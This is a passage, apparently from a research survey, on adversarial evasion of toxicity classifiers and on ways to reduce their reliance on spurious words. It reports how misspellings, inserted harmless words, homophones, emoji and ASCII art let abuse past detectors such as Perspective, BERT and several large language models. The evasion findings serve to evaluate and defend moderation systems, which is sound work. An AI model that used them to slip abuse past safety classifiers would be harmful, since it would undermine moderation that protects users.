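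The 2018 team also rescored the nine comments that Hosseini and colleagues had altered. The comments' average score had risen from 0.14 to 0.72, so Jigsaw had evidently improved Perspective. However, when the team removed the spaces from the original comments and added the word "love", all nine scored below 0.40, the threshold below which Perspective labeled comments unlikely to be toxic.

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to alter toxic comments by replacing single characters. The network learned from alterations that had worked against their own toxicity classifier, and they then tested its output on Perspective. They altered 136 toxic comments, replacing an average of five characters in each, and the mean score fell from 0.90 to 0.67. Perspective classed scores above 0.7 as toxic, and 42% of the altered comments no longer scored that high. That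 42% includes comments that scored between 0.3 and 0.7, which Perspective classed as uncertain rather than harmless.

Gil and colleagues checked whether people still found the altered comments abusive by showing 150 sentences to five annotators, none of whom saw both versions of the same toxic sentence. The annotators judged 89.8% of the unaltered toxic sentences to be toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones. The altered sentences came from a different version of the network than the one used on Perspective. That version needed more replacements per comment against the researchers' own classifier, 8.6 compared with about 5, so its sentences were probably no easier for the annotators to judge.

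Their own classifier read single characters, so unknown words could not explain its errors. Yet fewer than two replacements on average were enough to change its classification of 85% of the toxic comments, excluding those that mostly repeated profanities. A character-based model can still learn to rely on particular strings of letters, and fail to detect an insult when one of those strings changes.

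### When harmless words offset abuse

The added-word results come from spurious features that lower the score. The explanation for altered spellings doesn't apply to them, because every insult was still in the comment with its original spelling.

The invented classifier from the first section adds up word weights. Suppose that "love" occurred mostly in harmless training comments and has a weight of −2.0. The unknown token again has a weight of 0.

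| Comment | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| You naïve idiots | −2.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 3.4 = 1.4 | 0.80 |
| You naïve idiots, with "love" added | 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.6 | 0.35 |
| You naïve idiots, with the insult respelled | 1.4 − 3.4 = −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Both changes | 1.4 − 3.4 − 2.0 = −4.0 | 0.02 |

Respelling the insult removes the evidence of abuse, while adding "love" leaves that evidence in place but lowers the total score. A classifier that adds up the evidence from each word can't distinguish a word that makes a comment kinder from one that merely appeared in kind comments. The hashtag "gamergate" and the chatbots' "I'm sorry" could lower the score in the same way. Abusive writers can add anything the classifier has wrongly learned to treat as harmless, and those who have never heard of the classifier may do so by accident.

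The same arithmetic produces false positives when the spurious weight is positive. When Gröndahl and colleagues inserted a swear word into "You are great", Perspective's score rose from 0.03 to 0.82 because the strongly weighted swear word outweighed the friendly words.

Gröndahl and colleagues say the underlying fault is that classifiers judge how much of a comment is hateful instead of whether it contains any hate. A hateful comment stays hateful however much pleasant text follows it, but a classifier that adds up all the evidence can rate it as harmless if there is enough pleasant text. Spammers had already exploited this weakness with "good word attacks", padding their messages with words that a filter associated with legitimate email.

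The "love" result is weaker evidence for this account than the table's rows for added words. On the two character-based detectors, removing spaces and adding "love" gave F1 scores of 0.52 and 0.55, hardly lower than the 0.54 and 0.56 from removing spaces alone. The researchers didn't report how "love" alone affected Perspective's scores. In the added-word tests, they inserted between 10 and 50 words and left the hateful text intact, so those words must have caused the drop. Words from harmless training comments usually lowered F1 more than common English words did, as one would expect if the learned associations matter. For one neural network, F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.27 with common words and to 0.15 with words from harmless comments.

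Real classifiers differ from the simple sum in several ways. Some average the token weights, so even neutral words can lower the score. The three words of "You naïve idiots" have an average weight of 1.3, and adding three words with a weight of zero would halve it. Others emphasize the strongest signal. The classifier by Xiang and colleagues, for example, uses only the highest token score, so adding a harmless word can't cancel an insult. The added word can still affect the insult's score by changing its context, as the "brown" man example showed. Insults can also overlap, as in the "stupid idiot" example, so disguising only one of them may barely lower the score.

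In a transformer, the effect of "love" can also vary from sentence to sentence. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019) compared how altering letters and adding words affected BERT. To alter letters, they misspelled or disguised the words that a simple classifier associated with toxicity. To add words, they repeated harmless parts of the comment at its end.

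| Test comments | Recall, Wikipedia comments | Recall, tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Harmless words added | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Toxic words altered | 0.61 | 0.31 |

According to Kurita and colleagues, the difference arises because altering letters removes the toxicity signal, while adding words only dilutes it. The added words did far less damage here than in most of Gröndahl and colleagues' tests, perhaps because BERT handles context better than the older models. But the two teams also added different words. Kurita and colleagues repeated non-toxic words, many of which may have been close to neutral. BERT might have lost more recall if they had chosen words that it strongly associated with harmless comments.

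They also checked whether their changes had made the comments less offensive to people. Ten participants rated original or altered versions of 200 comments, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference. But half of the comments were harmless to begin with, so only 100 could have become less toxic.

### Misspelling without intent

A typing error can cause a classifier to miss an insult whether or not the writer meant to hide it. The film-review test used errors that people make on an ordinary keyboard, and HIIT's article describes bad grammar and awkward spelling as a problem for detectors, "intentional or not". Writers also stretch words for emphasis, as in "stupiiiid", which makes an insult easier for readers to notice, but a model may split the word into fragments.

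Dialect and slang can cause the same failure without any misspelling. "Eejit" is an established Irish word for an idiot, and "numpty" is a Scottish one. A classifier trained mostly on American comments may have had too few examples of either word to learn that it is an insult. It can also score a comment too high when the writer uses "sick" as praise.

Kurita and colleagues distinguish such natural variation from deliberate obfuscation. They point out that the commenters in their datasets had no toxicity filter to evade, so the datasets should contain little deliberate obfuscation. The datasets probably contain some, such as the broken-up swear words behind the "ck" error, which a writer might use out of politeness or to get past a simple list of banned words.

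People sometimes disguise words to avoid censorship rather than to hide abuse. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes how political activists in China get past keyword filters by replacing censored keywords with words that sound the same. A moderation system that treated every unfamiliar spelling as a likely insult would flag these activists, along with people who type carelessly or write in dialect.

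## How much obfuscation hides from detectors

Hosseini and colleagues measured the effect of misspellings by the drop in an average score, Gröndahl and colleagues by F1, and Gil and colleagues by the share of comments that no longer crossed a threshold. These measures aren't comparable, so the results don't show whether detectors improved between 2017 and 2019.

### Building a fair test

A site that relies on a detector needs to know how much of the abuse it now catches would get through if writers disguised it. A fair test has four steps:

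1. Collect abusive comments that the detector flags in their ordinary spelling.
2. Alter them.
3. Have people judge whether the altered comments are still abusive, and drop those that aren't.
4. Report the share of the remaining comments that the detector now misses, along with the share of altered harmless comments that it flags.

Without the first step, a comment that the detector would have missed anyway counts as a successful disguise. Without the third step, a change that destroyed the insult also counts as one. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, give the example of an automatic typing error that turns "dumb" into "dub", and a detector that passes "dub" has not made a mistake. The false positives in the fourth step matter because a detector could catch all disguised abuse by flagging every unusual spelling.

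Le and colleagues count only comments that the detector classified correctly before the change:

success rate = comments caught before and missed after / comments caught before

Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harder to Defend*, divide by everything that is toxic:

miss rate = toxic comments missed / all toxic comments

The next table applies both formulas to two invented detectors and the same 100 toxic comments. It assumes that neither detector catches an altered comment whose original it missed.

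| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in ordinary spelling | 80 | 40 |
| Caught after alteration | 50 | 30 |
| Success rate of the alteration | 30 of 80, or 37.5% | 10 of 40, or 25% |
| Miss rate after alteration | 50 of 100, or 50% | 70 of 100, or 70% |

Detector B looks more robust than A by the first formula and worse by the second. It loses less because it caught less to begin with, and most sites would still be better off with A. A reader who compared 25% for B in one paper with 50% for A in another would pick the wrong detector.

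The number of attempts matters as much as the starting set. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a database of altered spellings, distinguishes two terms that researchers often confuse. A perturbation is any altered version of a text, and an adversarial example is a perturbation that changes the model's answer. A collection of adversarial examples therefore has a 100% success rate against the model used to select them, however good that model is.

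How often a writer can get a comment past the same detector depends on how many respellings they can test. If each respelling independently has a 10% chance of getting past, a writer who can try 20 and see the result each time has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of finding one that works.

### Testing one ability at a time

*HateCheck*, which Paul Röttger and colleagues built in 2020, applies functional testing, a method from software engineering. Each of its 29 tests checks one ability, using short sentences with a clear correct label. The researchers drew up 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then kept those they could test with unambiguous English sentences. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I really can't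 stand cauliflower."

Five trained annotators checked each sentence, with a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.93. The researchers removed 173 sentences that were ambiguous or came from the same templates as ambiguous ones, leaving 3,728. The annotators also checked the misspelled sentences, so people could evidently still read them as hateful.

The researchers tested four systems in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were BERT models, one trained on the Davidson tweets and one on the Founta tweets. The others were Perspective, using its score for attacks on identity with a threshold of 50%, and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The table shows the share of hateful sentences that each system caught. The last two rows are averages weighted by the number of sentences in each test.

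| Hateful sentences | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9% | 58.6% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Letters missing | 59.3% | 47.9% | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Spaces between words missing | 68.1% | 51.1% | 80.1% | 13.5% |
| Spaces added inside words | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Digits in place of letters | 48.0% | 43.9% | 68.2% | 16.2% |
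| All five spelling tests | 56.7% | 47.1% | 76.4% | 13.3% |
| The 13 other hateful tests | 83.5% | 73.3% | 95.1% | 7.2% |

Perspective missed about a quarter of the misspelled sentences, compared with one in twenty of the others. The drop was larger for both BERT models, which did worst on added spaces and digits. SiftNinja caught a larger share of the misspelled sentences than of the ordinary ones, but it caught too little hate of any kind for this to show that it handles misspellings well. The last two rows also cover different sentences, so some of the gap between them may come from content instead of spelling.

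Every misspelled sentence in the suite is hateful, so the suite covers only half of the fourth step. A system that flagged all odd spellings would have scored 100% on these five tests. Some of Perspective's success with misspellings may come from a general tendency to flag too much. Even with ordinary spelling, it correctly left only 48.2% of the harmless sentences unflagged, and only 3.8% of those that negated a hateful statement. The researchers caution that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a system lacks a particular weakness.

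### Invented misspellings and real ones

The *HateCheck* sentences were made by hand, and many other tests use programs that alter text by fixed rules. Le and colleagues checked whether people write the way these programs do. They had three such programs generate altered spellings of offensive words, then looked for those spellings in real comments. On Reddit, they looked for variants of five common swear words and counted a spelling as real if at least 50 people had used it. For news sites, they searched 34 million comments for variants of more than 3,000 words.

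| Source of the altered spellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| Program imitating typing errors | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| Program adding accents | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| Program using homoglyphs | 0% | 0.27% |
| Spellings collected from real users | 82.4% | 55.7% |

The last row comes from the researchers' own collection of more than 600,000 altered spellings, extracted from about 18 million sentences in nine datasets. People repeat letters for emphasis, insert hyphens, capitalise part of a word to bring out a second meaning, and respell words by sound. The percentages count each spelling once, so one that a single person used has the same weight as one that thousands use. These figures show that most rule-based spellings are rare or absent in real comments, but they don't measure how much of a site's disguised abuse each method covers.

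The researchers also showed people pairs of altered comments, one with collected spellings and one with imitated typing errors. People judged that the collected spellings preserved the original meaning better and looked more like human writing, and both differences were statistically significant. Because people only judged which version was better, this comparison doesn't measure what share of either kind remained abusive.

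Collected spellings can fool detectors about as often as program-generated typing errors. When a program searched the collection for a spelling that fooled the detector, it succeeded on 71% to 82% of the comments that BERT had caught and 78% to 93% of those that RoBERTa had caught, depending on the dataset. The typing-error program had similar success. But each success rate applies only to a particular kind of alteration and a particular detector. Added accents, for example, fooled RoBERTa almost every time but BERT at most 13% of the time, because BERT's standard preprocessing strips accents before the text reaches the model.

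How the spellings were chosen made a much larger difference on Perspective. Le and colleagues tested it on 200 toxic comments, of which it caught 95%. It still caught 90% when collected spellings were inserted at random into a quarter of each comment, and 82% when half of each comment was altered. When a program searched for the most damaging spellings, using imitated typing errors as well as the collection, Perspective caught only 12%. (The paper calls these figures precision, but every comment was toxic, so they must be the share caught.) By the success-rate formula, randomly altering half of each comment hid roughly 14% of the comments Perspective had caught, and the search hid about 87%.

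In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) built a test set of altered spellings that people wrote and verified. They report that these spellings have different characteristics from those in earlier algorithm-generated toxic datasets, which fits Le and colleagues' counts.

Tests that use real users' spellings, without searching for those that fool the detector, better predict how it will perform on ordinary traffic, where most writers never see a score. Their results are still only approximate, because Le and colleagues chose how much of each comment to alter and did not compare the results with a detector's performance on comments that were already disguised when posted. Results from tests that include a search are relevant where writers get feedback, as they did from Talk's warning.

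### Language models in 2024

Large language models have more general knowledge of language than a BERT model trained on tweets, but character substitution still hid some abuse from all ten that Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2024) tested in *Read Over the Lines*. Among OpenAI's models, o1-preview missed 28% of cases, o1-mini 36%, GPT-4o 41% and GPT-4o mini 67%. Of Google's open Gemma 2 models, the larger missed 52% and the smaller 72%. Llama 3.1 missed 96% in its 8-billion-parameter version and 100% in its 70-billion-parameter version, and Phi 3.5 mini and Mistral Nemo also missed every case.

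The larger model did better in the Gemma and GPT-4o pairs but not in the Llama pair, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. The published rates also don't show how often each model missed the same phrases in ordinary spelling. A model that missed many of them even unaltered would look very vulnerable to altered characters, as Detector B does under the second formula. Phrases drawn as ASCII art, which forms pictures out of keyboard characters, got past all ten models every time.

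These results are two years old, and developers have since replaced most of the models. But they show that "language models can read misspellings" was too general a claim even then, because the same change hid about a quarter of the abuse from one model and all of it from another.

### Disguise in Chinese

Two 2026 tests include newer models, but both use Chinese, where disguise works differently. A writer can't add a letter to a Chinese character but can often replace the character with another that sounds the same, and each character in the result is ordinary. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the English suite to ten languages, had to adapt its spelling tests to the Arabic and Chinese scripts.

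In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested homophones and emoji on 4,582 Chinese sentences, about half of them offensive. Where possible, they chose harmless sentences that contained swear words, so that a detector couldn't succeed by looking for those words. They then altered 30% of the text in every sentence, including the harmless ones. They say that sentences with more changes became hard to understand, but they don't report checking whether people could read the whole altered set.

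The table gives F1 averaged over the offensive and harmless classes. The researchers fine-tuned the three smaller language models on a different Chinese dataset and only prompted GPT-4o. All four received their instructions in Chinese.

| Detector | Original | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector, based on BERT | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
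| Qwen 1.5 | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

GPT-4o lost the most performance to homophones but was still the best detector afterwards. With English instructions, its F1 fell from 0.764 on the original sentences to 0.621 on the emoji sentences, more than three times the drop with Chinese instructions.

Altering the harmless sentences makes this a fairer test than one with abuse alone. But averaged F1 combines missed abuse and false alarms, so a drop of 0.07 could reflect an increase in either or both.

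Xiao and colleagues also tried giving the models each sentence's pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters. Homophones have the same or nearly the same pinyin, so this might have helped the models recognize the disguised words. The researchers report that it made every model worse on the homophone sentences, but their figures show that GPT-4o improved slightly, from 0.727 to 0.741. The three smaller models did get worse with Chinese instructions, perhaps because they had learned little about how written characters correspond to sounds.

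*SinoGlyphBench*, from September 2026, compares 12 language models' verdicts on texts before and after changes to the shapes of characters, in 176,916 pairs. After the changes, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of harmless texts that they flagged rose by 4.7 points.

The increase in wrongly flagged harmless comments could create more work for moderators than the increase in missed harmful ones. Suppose a site has 10,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful and all disguised, while only one in twenty of the harmless comments contains altered characters. If the averages held on this site, its detector would miss about 6 more harmful comments and wrongly flag about 23 more harmless ones.

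### Spelling or meaning?

A detector can miss a disguised insult because it can't recover the original word, or because it wouldn't have understood the insult in ordinary spelling either. Kang and colleagues give the example "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain," which contains no insulting word. Replacing "brain" with an emoji disguises the insult further, but a detector that misses the sarcasm would miss the insult without the emoji too.

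Their study adds the two difficulties one after the other. A language model first wrote toxic replies to Chinese discussion topics. The researchers then trained it to express the same hostility less directly, and finally had other models alter the text with homophones, swapped characters, traditional forms and emoji. They tested two commercial moderation services and five language models. The table gives the share of toxic texts each missed.

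| Detector | First version | Indirect wording | Indirect wording, altered characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 84.1% | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| Baidu | 83.7% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.2% | 41.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.6% | 44.8% | 46.7% |
| Average | 59.5% | 68.4% | 69.5% |

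Indirect wording raised the average miss rate by 8.9 points, while altered characters raised it by only 1.1. However, most of the misses were already present before the rewriting. The detectors also missed 52% to 60% of the toxic texts in five existing Chinese datasets. These rates include toxic texts that a detector would have passed in any form, so 69.5% is not the share of abuse that the rewriting hid. Some of the misses may also reflect differences between the detectors' criteria for toxicity and those used for the labels.

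Three annotators gave the altered texts an average harmfulness rating of 3.97 on a five-point scale, so the small effect of altering characters isn't due to the texts becoming harmless. The annotators found the altered texts less natural, rating them 3.59 on average, compared with 4.20 before the characters were changed.

The average also hides differences between the four kinds of alteration. Kang and colleagues report each kind separately for Gemini, GPT, Claude and Qwen, which together missed 64.1% of the indirect texts before any characters were changed. Homophones raised this to 68.1%, swapped characters and traditional forms raised it by about one point each, and emoji lowered it to 63.6%. Qwen's miss rate rose by 8 points with homophones but fell by 3 with emoji.

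The comparison between wording and spelling is uneven. Kang and colleagues rewarded their model for indirect replies that got past a detector, but the models that altered the characters had no such reward. The first two columns also use different sets of texts, 725 and 1,055 respectively. And the rewording came before the character changes, so it had already removed many of the open insults that a misspelling could have hidden.

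For texts that came from direct attacks, rewording raised GPT-5.4's miss rate from 44.4% to 51.5%. Altering characters then raised it only to 52.9%, even though these texts should have kept more of their open insults. For texts that came from sarcastic posts, rewording raised the miss rate from 60.5% to 82.7%, and altering characters then raised it to 85.0%.

Xiao and colleagues' examples also suggest that some failures attributed to disguise happen because the model misunderstands the words. GPT-4o failed to flag one sentence because it took a slang insult literally, as the name of a sweet, although the insult was spelled as usual. It correctly flagged another sentence but misread a disguised word as "domestic violence" when the writer meant an online attack. The results count the second case as a success, so a detector's score can overstate how well it understands disguised words.

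In *HateCheck*, three older detectors were worse at catching misspelled sentences than sentences that demeaned a group indirectly. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets caught 56.7% of the misspelled sentences and 71.4% of the indirect ones. The other BERT model caught 47.1% and 61.4%, and Perspective 76.4% and 85.0%. Newer language models appear to be worse at catching indirect meaning than altered spelling, though the evidence comes from different languages and very different texts. Comparing the two effects directly would require testing the same detectors on four versions of each comment: an open insult and an indirect one, each in ordinary and altered spelling. Kang and colleagues' experiment left out the open insult in altered spelling, the version most likely to show a large effect from spelling alone.

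## Reducing reliance on spurious features

Once a key-token review has shown that a classifier relies on "football" or "gay", its developers can change the training comments, the training method or the labels. Most of these changes aim to make the classifier flag fewer harmless comments, but they can also remove evidence it needs to recognise abuse.

### Adding harmless examples

The most direct remedy is to add harmless comments that contain the suspect term. Dixon and colleagues, who found the high scores for "I am a gay man", rebalanced their training data in this way. Suppose that 10% of a large training set is toxic, and that "gay" occurs in 400 comments, 200 of them toxic. The number m of harmless comments needed to make the word uninformative is given by

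200 / (400 + m) = 0.10, so m = 1,600

Deleting toxic comments would also work, but only 22 of the 200 could stay, and toxic examples are usually scarcer than harmless ones. Adding harmless comments reverses the biased collection in Gardner and colleagues' model.

The developers have to know the term beforehand and repeat the work for each additional term. The new comments should also resemble those on the site. If all 1,600 came from encyclopedia articles, the classifier could learn that encyclopedic prose is harmless and still flag "gay" in a casual remark.

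### Removing or masking the term

Developers can also hide the term from the classifier during training. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, tested this on posts from Reddit, Twitter, the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They chose datasets built without keyword searches and ranked tokens by their PMI with hate speech, averaged over the four platforms.

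Two annotators then sorted the top 200 tokens by whether they were potentially hateful and whether they referred to a minority group. Their chance-adjusted agreement was 0.69, rising to 0.83 after discussion. "Idiots" counted as an authentic clue, "Muslim" and "women" as spurious identity terms, and "people" and "country" as other spurious terms.

Removal deletes the listed words from the training posts. The classifier then has to predict the label from the remaining words, so it may learn to associate some of them with the label instead. Masking replaces every listed word with a single placeholder that never appears in the posts the classifier scores later. The classifier can learn to associate the placeholder with the label during training without affecting later scores.

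The researchers trained BERT on each platform and tested it on the other three. The table averages the results over these twelve combinations. F1 is the average for the hateful and harmless classes, and the last column shows how often the classifier flagged harmless posts with identity terms.

| Change to the training posts | F1 | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Other spurious terms removed | 63.9 | 25.6% |
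| Other spurious terms masked | 63.9 | 23.2% |
| Identity terms removed | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Identity terms masked | 62.0 | 11.8% |

Masking identity terms halved false positives but lowered F1 by two points. Some loss is understandable because hate speech targets groups, so a word that names a group is weak evidence of hate speech. The researchers don't report separately how many more hateful posts the masked classifiers missed.

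Removing the other spurious terms did little on average and sometimes made the classifier worse. After the researchers removed them from the Twitter training posts, the classifier flagged 54.2% of harmless Stormfront posts containing identity terms, up from 40.2%. The classifier may have relied more on identity terms once it could no longer use words such as "people", although the results varied considerably between training runs.

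### Separating spurious words from genuine ones

Sorting tokens by hand is slow. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a second classifier to do most of it. Their method approximates Eisenstein's swap test using sentences already in the dataset. For each sentence that contains a word, it looks at up to five words on either side and finds the most similar context that contains a different word in that position. It then compares the two labels:

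τ = (1/N) Σ (y − y*)

Here y is the label of the original sentence, y* is the label of its match, and N is the number of sentences that contain the word. A toxic label counts as 1 and a harmless one as −1. If "idiot" occurs in four toxic sentences and three of their four matches are harmless, its τ is (2 + 2 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 1.5. If "lifetime" occurs in four toxic sentences but all four matches are toxic too, its τ is 0, which suggests that something else made those sentences toxic.

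A small dataset may contain no good match, which makes τ unreliable, so Wang and Culotta also gave their word classifier other information, including how similar the matches were. People had labelled 113 words from a set of online comments and 117 from a set of tweets as spurious or genuine. The word classifier's AUC was 0.82 for the comments and 0.69 for the tweets. When trained on the other dataset's words, it reached 0.73 and 0.74 respectively, so a developer could reuse one set of labelled words on a new site. The classifier still made some serious mistakes. For example, it ranked "parasites" among the five words from the comments most likely to be spurious, but the human labellers had called the word genuine.

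The researchers then removed words from a simple word-based toxicity classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They measured accuracy separately on sentences where a spurious word misled the classifier and sentences where it helped. The first group consisted of harmless sentences that contained a word associated with abuse. Accuracy on this group rose by up to 20 percentage points for the comments and up to 30 for the tweets.

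These are the largest gains seen at any point in the process, not gains obtained with a stopping rule. Wang and Culotta report the accompanying losses only for film and book reviews, where AUC fell by about 20 points on sentences where the spurious words had helped the classifier. Those sentences outnumbered the others, so performance on the two groups combined also fell. Worst-group accuracy, the lower of the two groups' accuracies, can therefore improve while the classifier makes more mistakes overall.

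### Penalising the attribution score

Instead of hiding a term, developers can discourage the classifier from reacting to it. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the labels. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, added the squared attribution scores of listed terms to it:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

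L′ is the ordinary loss, φ(w) is the attribution score of term w, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers the terms in the comment that appear on a list of 25 identity terms, which the researchers chose from the most heavily weighted words in a simple classifier.

One training step shows the effect. Suppose that the invented logistic classifier has a constant of −2.5 and gives "gay" a weight of 2.0 and the other words in "my gay neighbour" a weight of 0. The sum is −0.5 and the score 0.38, although the comment is harmless. Removing "gay" lowers the sum by 2.0, so φ is 2.0. With α = 0.1, the loss is

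L = −ln(1 − 0.38) + 0.1 × 2.0² = 0.47 + 0.40 = 0.87

Training moves the weight against the gradient of this loss. The ordinary loss contributes 0.38, the score minus the correct label of 0, and the penalty contributes 2 × 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.40. With a step size of 0.5, the new weight is

2.0 − 0.5 × (0.38 + 0.40) = 1.61

Without the penalty it would be 1.81. The penalty also acts on abusive comments. If an abusive comment containing "gay" scored 0.60, the ordinary loss would contribute 0.60 − 1 = −0.40, which would raise the weight, but the penalty would cancel this contribution exactly.

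In this simple classifier, the penalty only shrinks a weight. In BERT, a term can affect the score differently in different sentences, and the researchers wanted to preserve that ability. Their preferred attribution method, sampling and occlusion, uses a language model to replace the words around the term many times. It measures how much masking the term changes the score in each version and averages the changes. If "gay" raises the score by 1 in half of the versions and lowers it by 1 in the other half, φ is 0 and there is no penalty, so the classifier can still use the combination of the term and its context. Ordinary occlusion masks the term only in the original comment, so its penalty also discourages useful effects of that combination.

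Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 Gab posts. They tested it on a test set of Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the listed terms and that they assumed to be free of hate speech. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Recall, Gab | F1, Gab | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 66.8% | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Listed terms removed | 60.1% | 63.4 | 10.2% |
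| Ordinary occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.7% | 64.1 | 10.6% |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1.0 | 69.4% | 66.7 | 9.9% |

With α = 1.0, the penalty reduced wrong flags about as much as removing the terms did, but without the loss of recall. The weaker penalty gave the best F1 but left many more wrong flags. The differences in F1 between ordinary BERT and the two sampling-and-occlusion versions are small compared with the variation between runs.

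Ordinary BERT wrongly flagged fewer news articles when trained on Stormfront posts, at 7.7%. The stronger penalty reduced this to 4.6% with almost the same F1.

### Keeping words close to their earlier meanings

The penalty needs a list of terms. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for a remedy that needs no such list. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, they started from how fine-tuning changes a model's internal representations of words.

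One study fine-tuned RoBERTa on a balanced sample of Civil Comments. It created a spurious feature by filtering the training comments so that every one containing "people" was toxic. It then compared the word's nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar internal representations, before and after fine-tuning. The neighbours of "people" included "women", "things" and "person" before fine-tuning, and "stupidity" and "idiots" afterwards. The model now represented "people" much as it represented an insult, and so could treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

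Chew and colleagues measured this shift with a spurious score:

spurious score = (1/K) Σ | f*(nᵢ before) − f*(nᵢ after) |

Here nᵢ is the word's i-th nearest neighbour, K is 100, and f* gives the toxicity probability from a reference model trained on comments without the planted bias. The score for "people" was 28.7 percentage points after fine-tuning on the biased comments and 2.8 after fine-tuning on unbiased ones.

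To limit the shift, the researchers restricted how far fine-tuning could change the model. One version freezes the original model and trains only the final layer that produces the score. Another trains everything but adds a penalty for moving each parameter θᵢ away from its value θᵢ⁰ before fine-tuning:

L = L′ + λ Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

A third penalises changes in the representation of each token, and a fourth freezes the model but trains a set of extra inputs alongside the final layer. The table gives accuracy on test comments with the planted bias and on unbiased test comments that contain "people".

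| Training | Biased test comments | Unbiased comments with "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Frozen model | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on changed representations | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Trained extra inputs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Penalty on changed parameters | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased comments | 85.2% | 82.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the biased comments did no better than guessing when the word "people" was no longer a useful clue. The parameter penalty recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but lowered accuracy on the biased test by 1.7 points. Freezing the model lowered it by 11.2 points, probably because a final layer alone can't adapt the representations to the task.

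The planted bias was extreme, since "people" predicted toxicity perfectly in the training comments. The researchers also tested weaker planted biases in shopping reviews, where 80% or 90% of the texts with a word had the same label. Words again moved towards the wrong neighbours, but the researchers give no accuracy figures for those cases. They found the same shift without a planted bias in their sample of Civil Comments, where the neighbours of "Canada" changed from other countries to words such as "ridiculous" and "idiots".

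The method assumes that the original model has no harmful associations. The researchers acknowledge that it can't correct biases from pretraining. In one of their examples, "racist" was already among the nearest neighbours of "black" before any fine-tuning, and holding the representation in place would preserve that association.

### Learning how much to trust each label

Cheng and colleagues adjusted the labels during training. Each of their chatbot answers had six labels, three from people and three from language models. A small neural network takes the answer as input and gives each labeller a weight, and the weighted average of the labels becomes a "soft" label between 0 and 1. If three labellers with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 label an answer toxic and the others don't, its soft label is 0.7, although an unweighted vote would be tied.

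The weights come from a second set of 1,000 texts with verified labels. The researchers divided these texts into groups by topic and by correct label, such as toxic answers about gambling. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Make a trial update of the classifier using the current soft labels.
2. Adjust the labeller weights so that this trial update would lower the classifier's loss on the group with the highest loss.
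3. Make the real update of the classifier using the new soft labels.

The method therefore favours labels that help the classifier with the verified texts it handles worst. The table compares it with some alternatives on average accuracy over the groups and accuracy on the worst group.

| Training for the chatbot answers | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.2% | 59.6% |
| Soft labels with equal weights | 85.5% | 62.6% |
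| Verified texts only, focusing on the worst group | 85.0% | 67.1% |
| Learned weights, without topic groups | 86.7% | 68.3% |
| Learned weights, with topic groups | 89.8% | 77.8% |

On HateXplain, a public set of posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, the full method reached 79.2% on average and 72.5% on the worst group. The best competing figures were 77.2% and 69.8%. The full method took about twice as long to train as most of the alternatives.

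It is unclear how much of the large worst-group gain on the chatbot answers came from reduced reliance on spurious phrases. The groups are based on topics, and a topic can contain answers with and without an apology. Average accuracy also rose by several points, as one would expect if the method simply produced better labels. A more direct test would group the answers by whether they contain a refusal phrase and whether they are toxic, then compare accuracy on toxic answers that contain the phrase.

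### When the labels themselves are biased

The remedies for individual words work best when the labels are right but the sample is skewed. For example, the Waseem and Hovy data lacked harmless football tweets, so adding some would help. With dialect, the labels themselves can be wrong, because labellers may mark a harmless tweet as toxic for the way its writer speaks. Adding more tweets labelled the same way would repeat the error.

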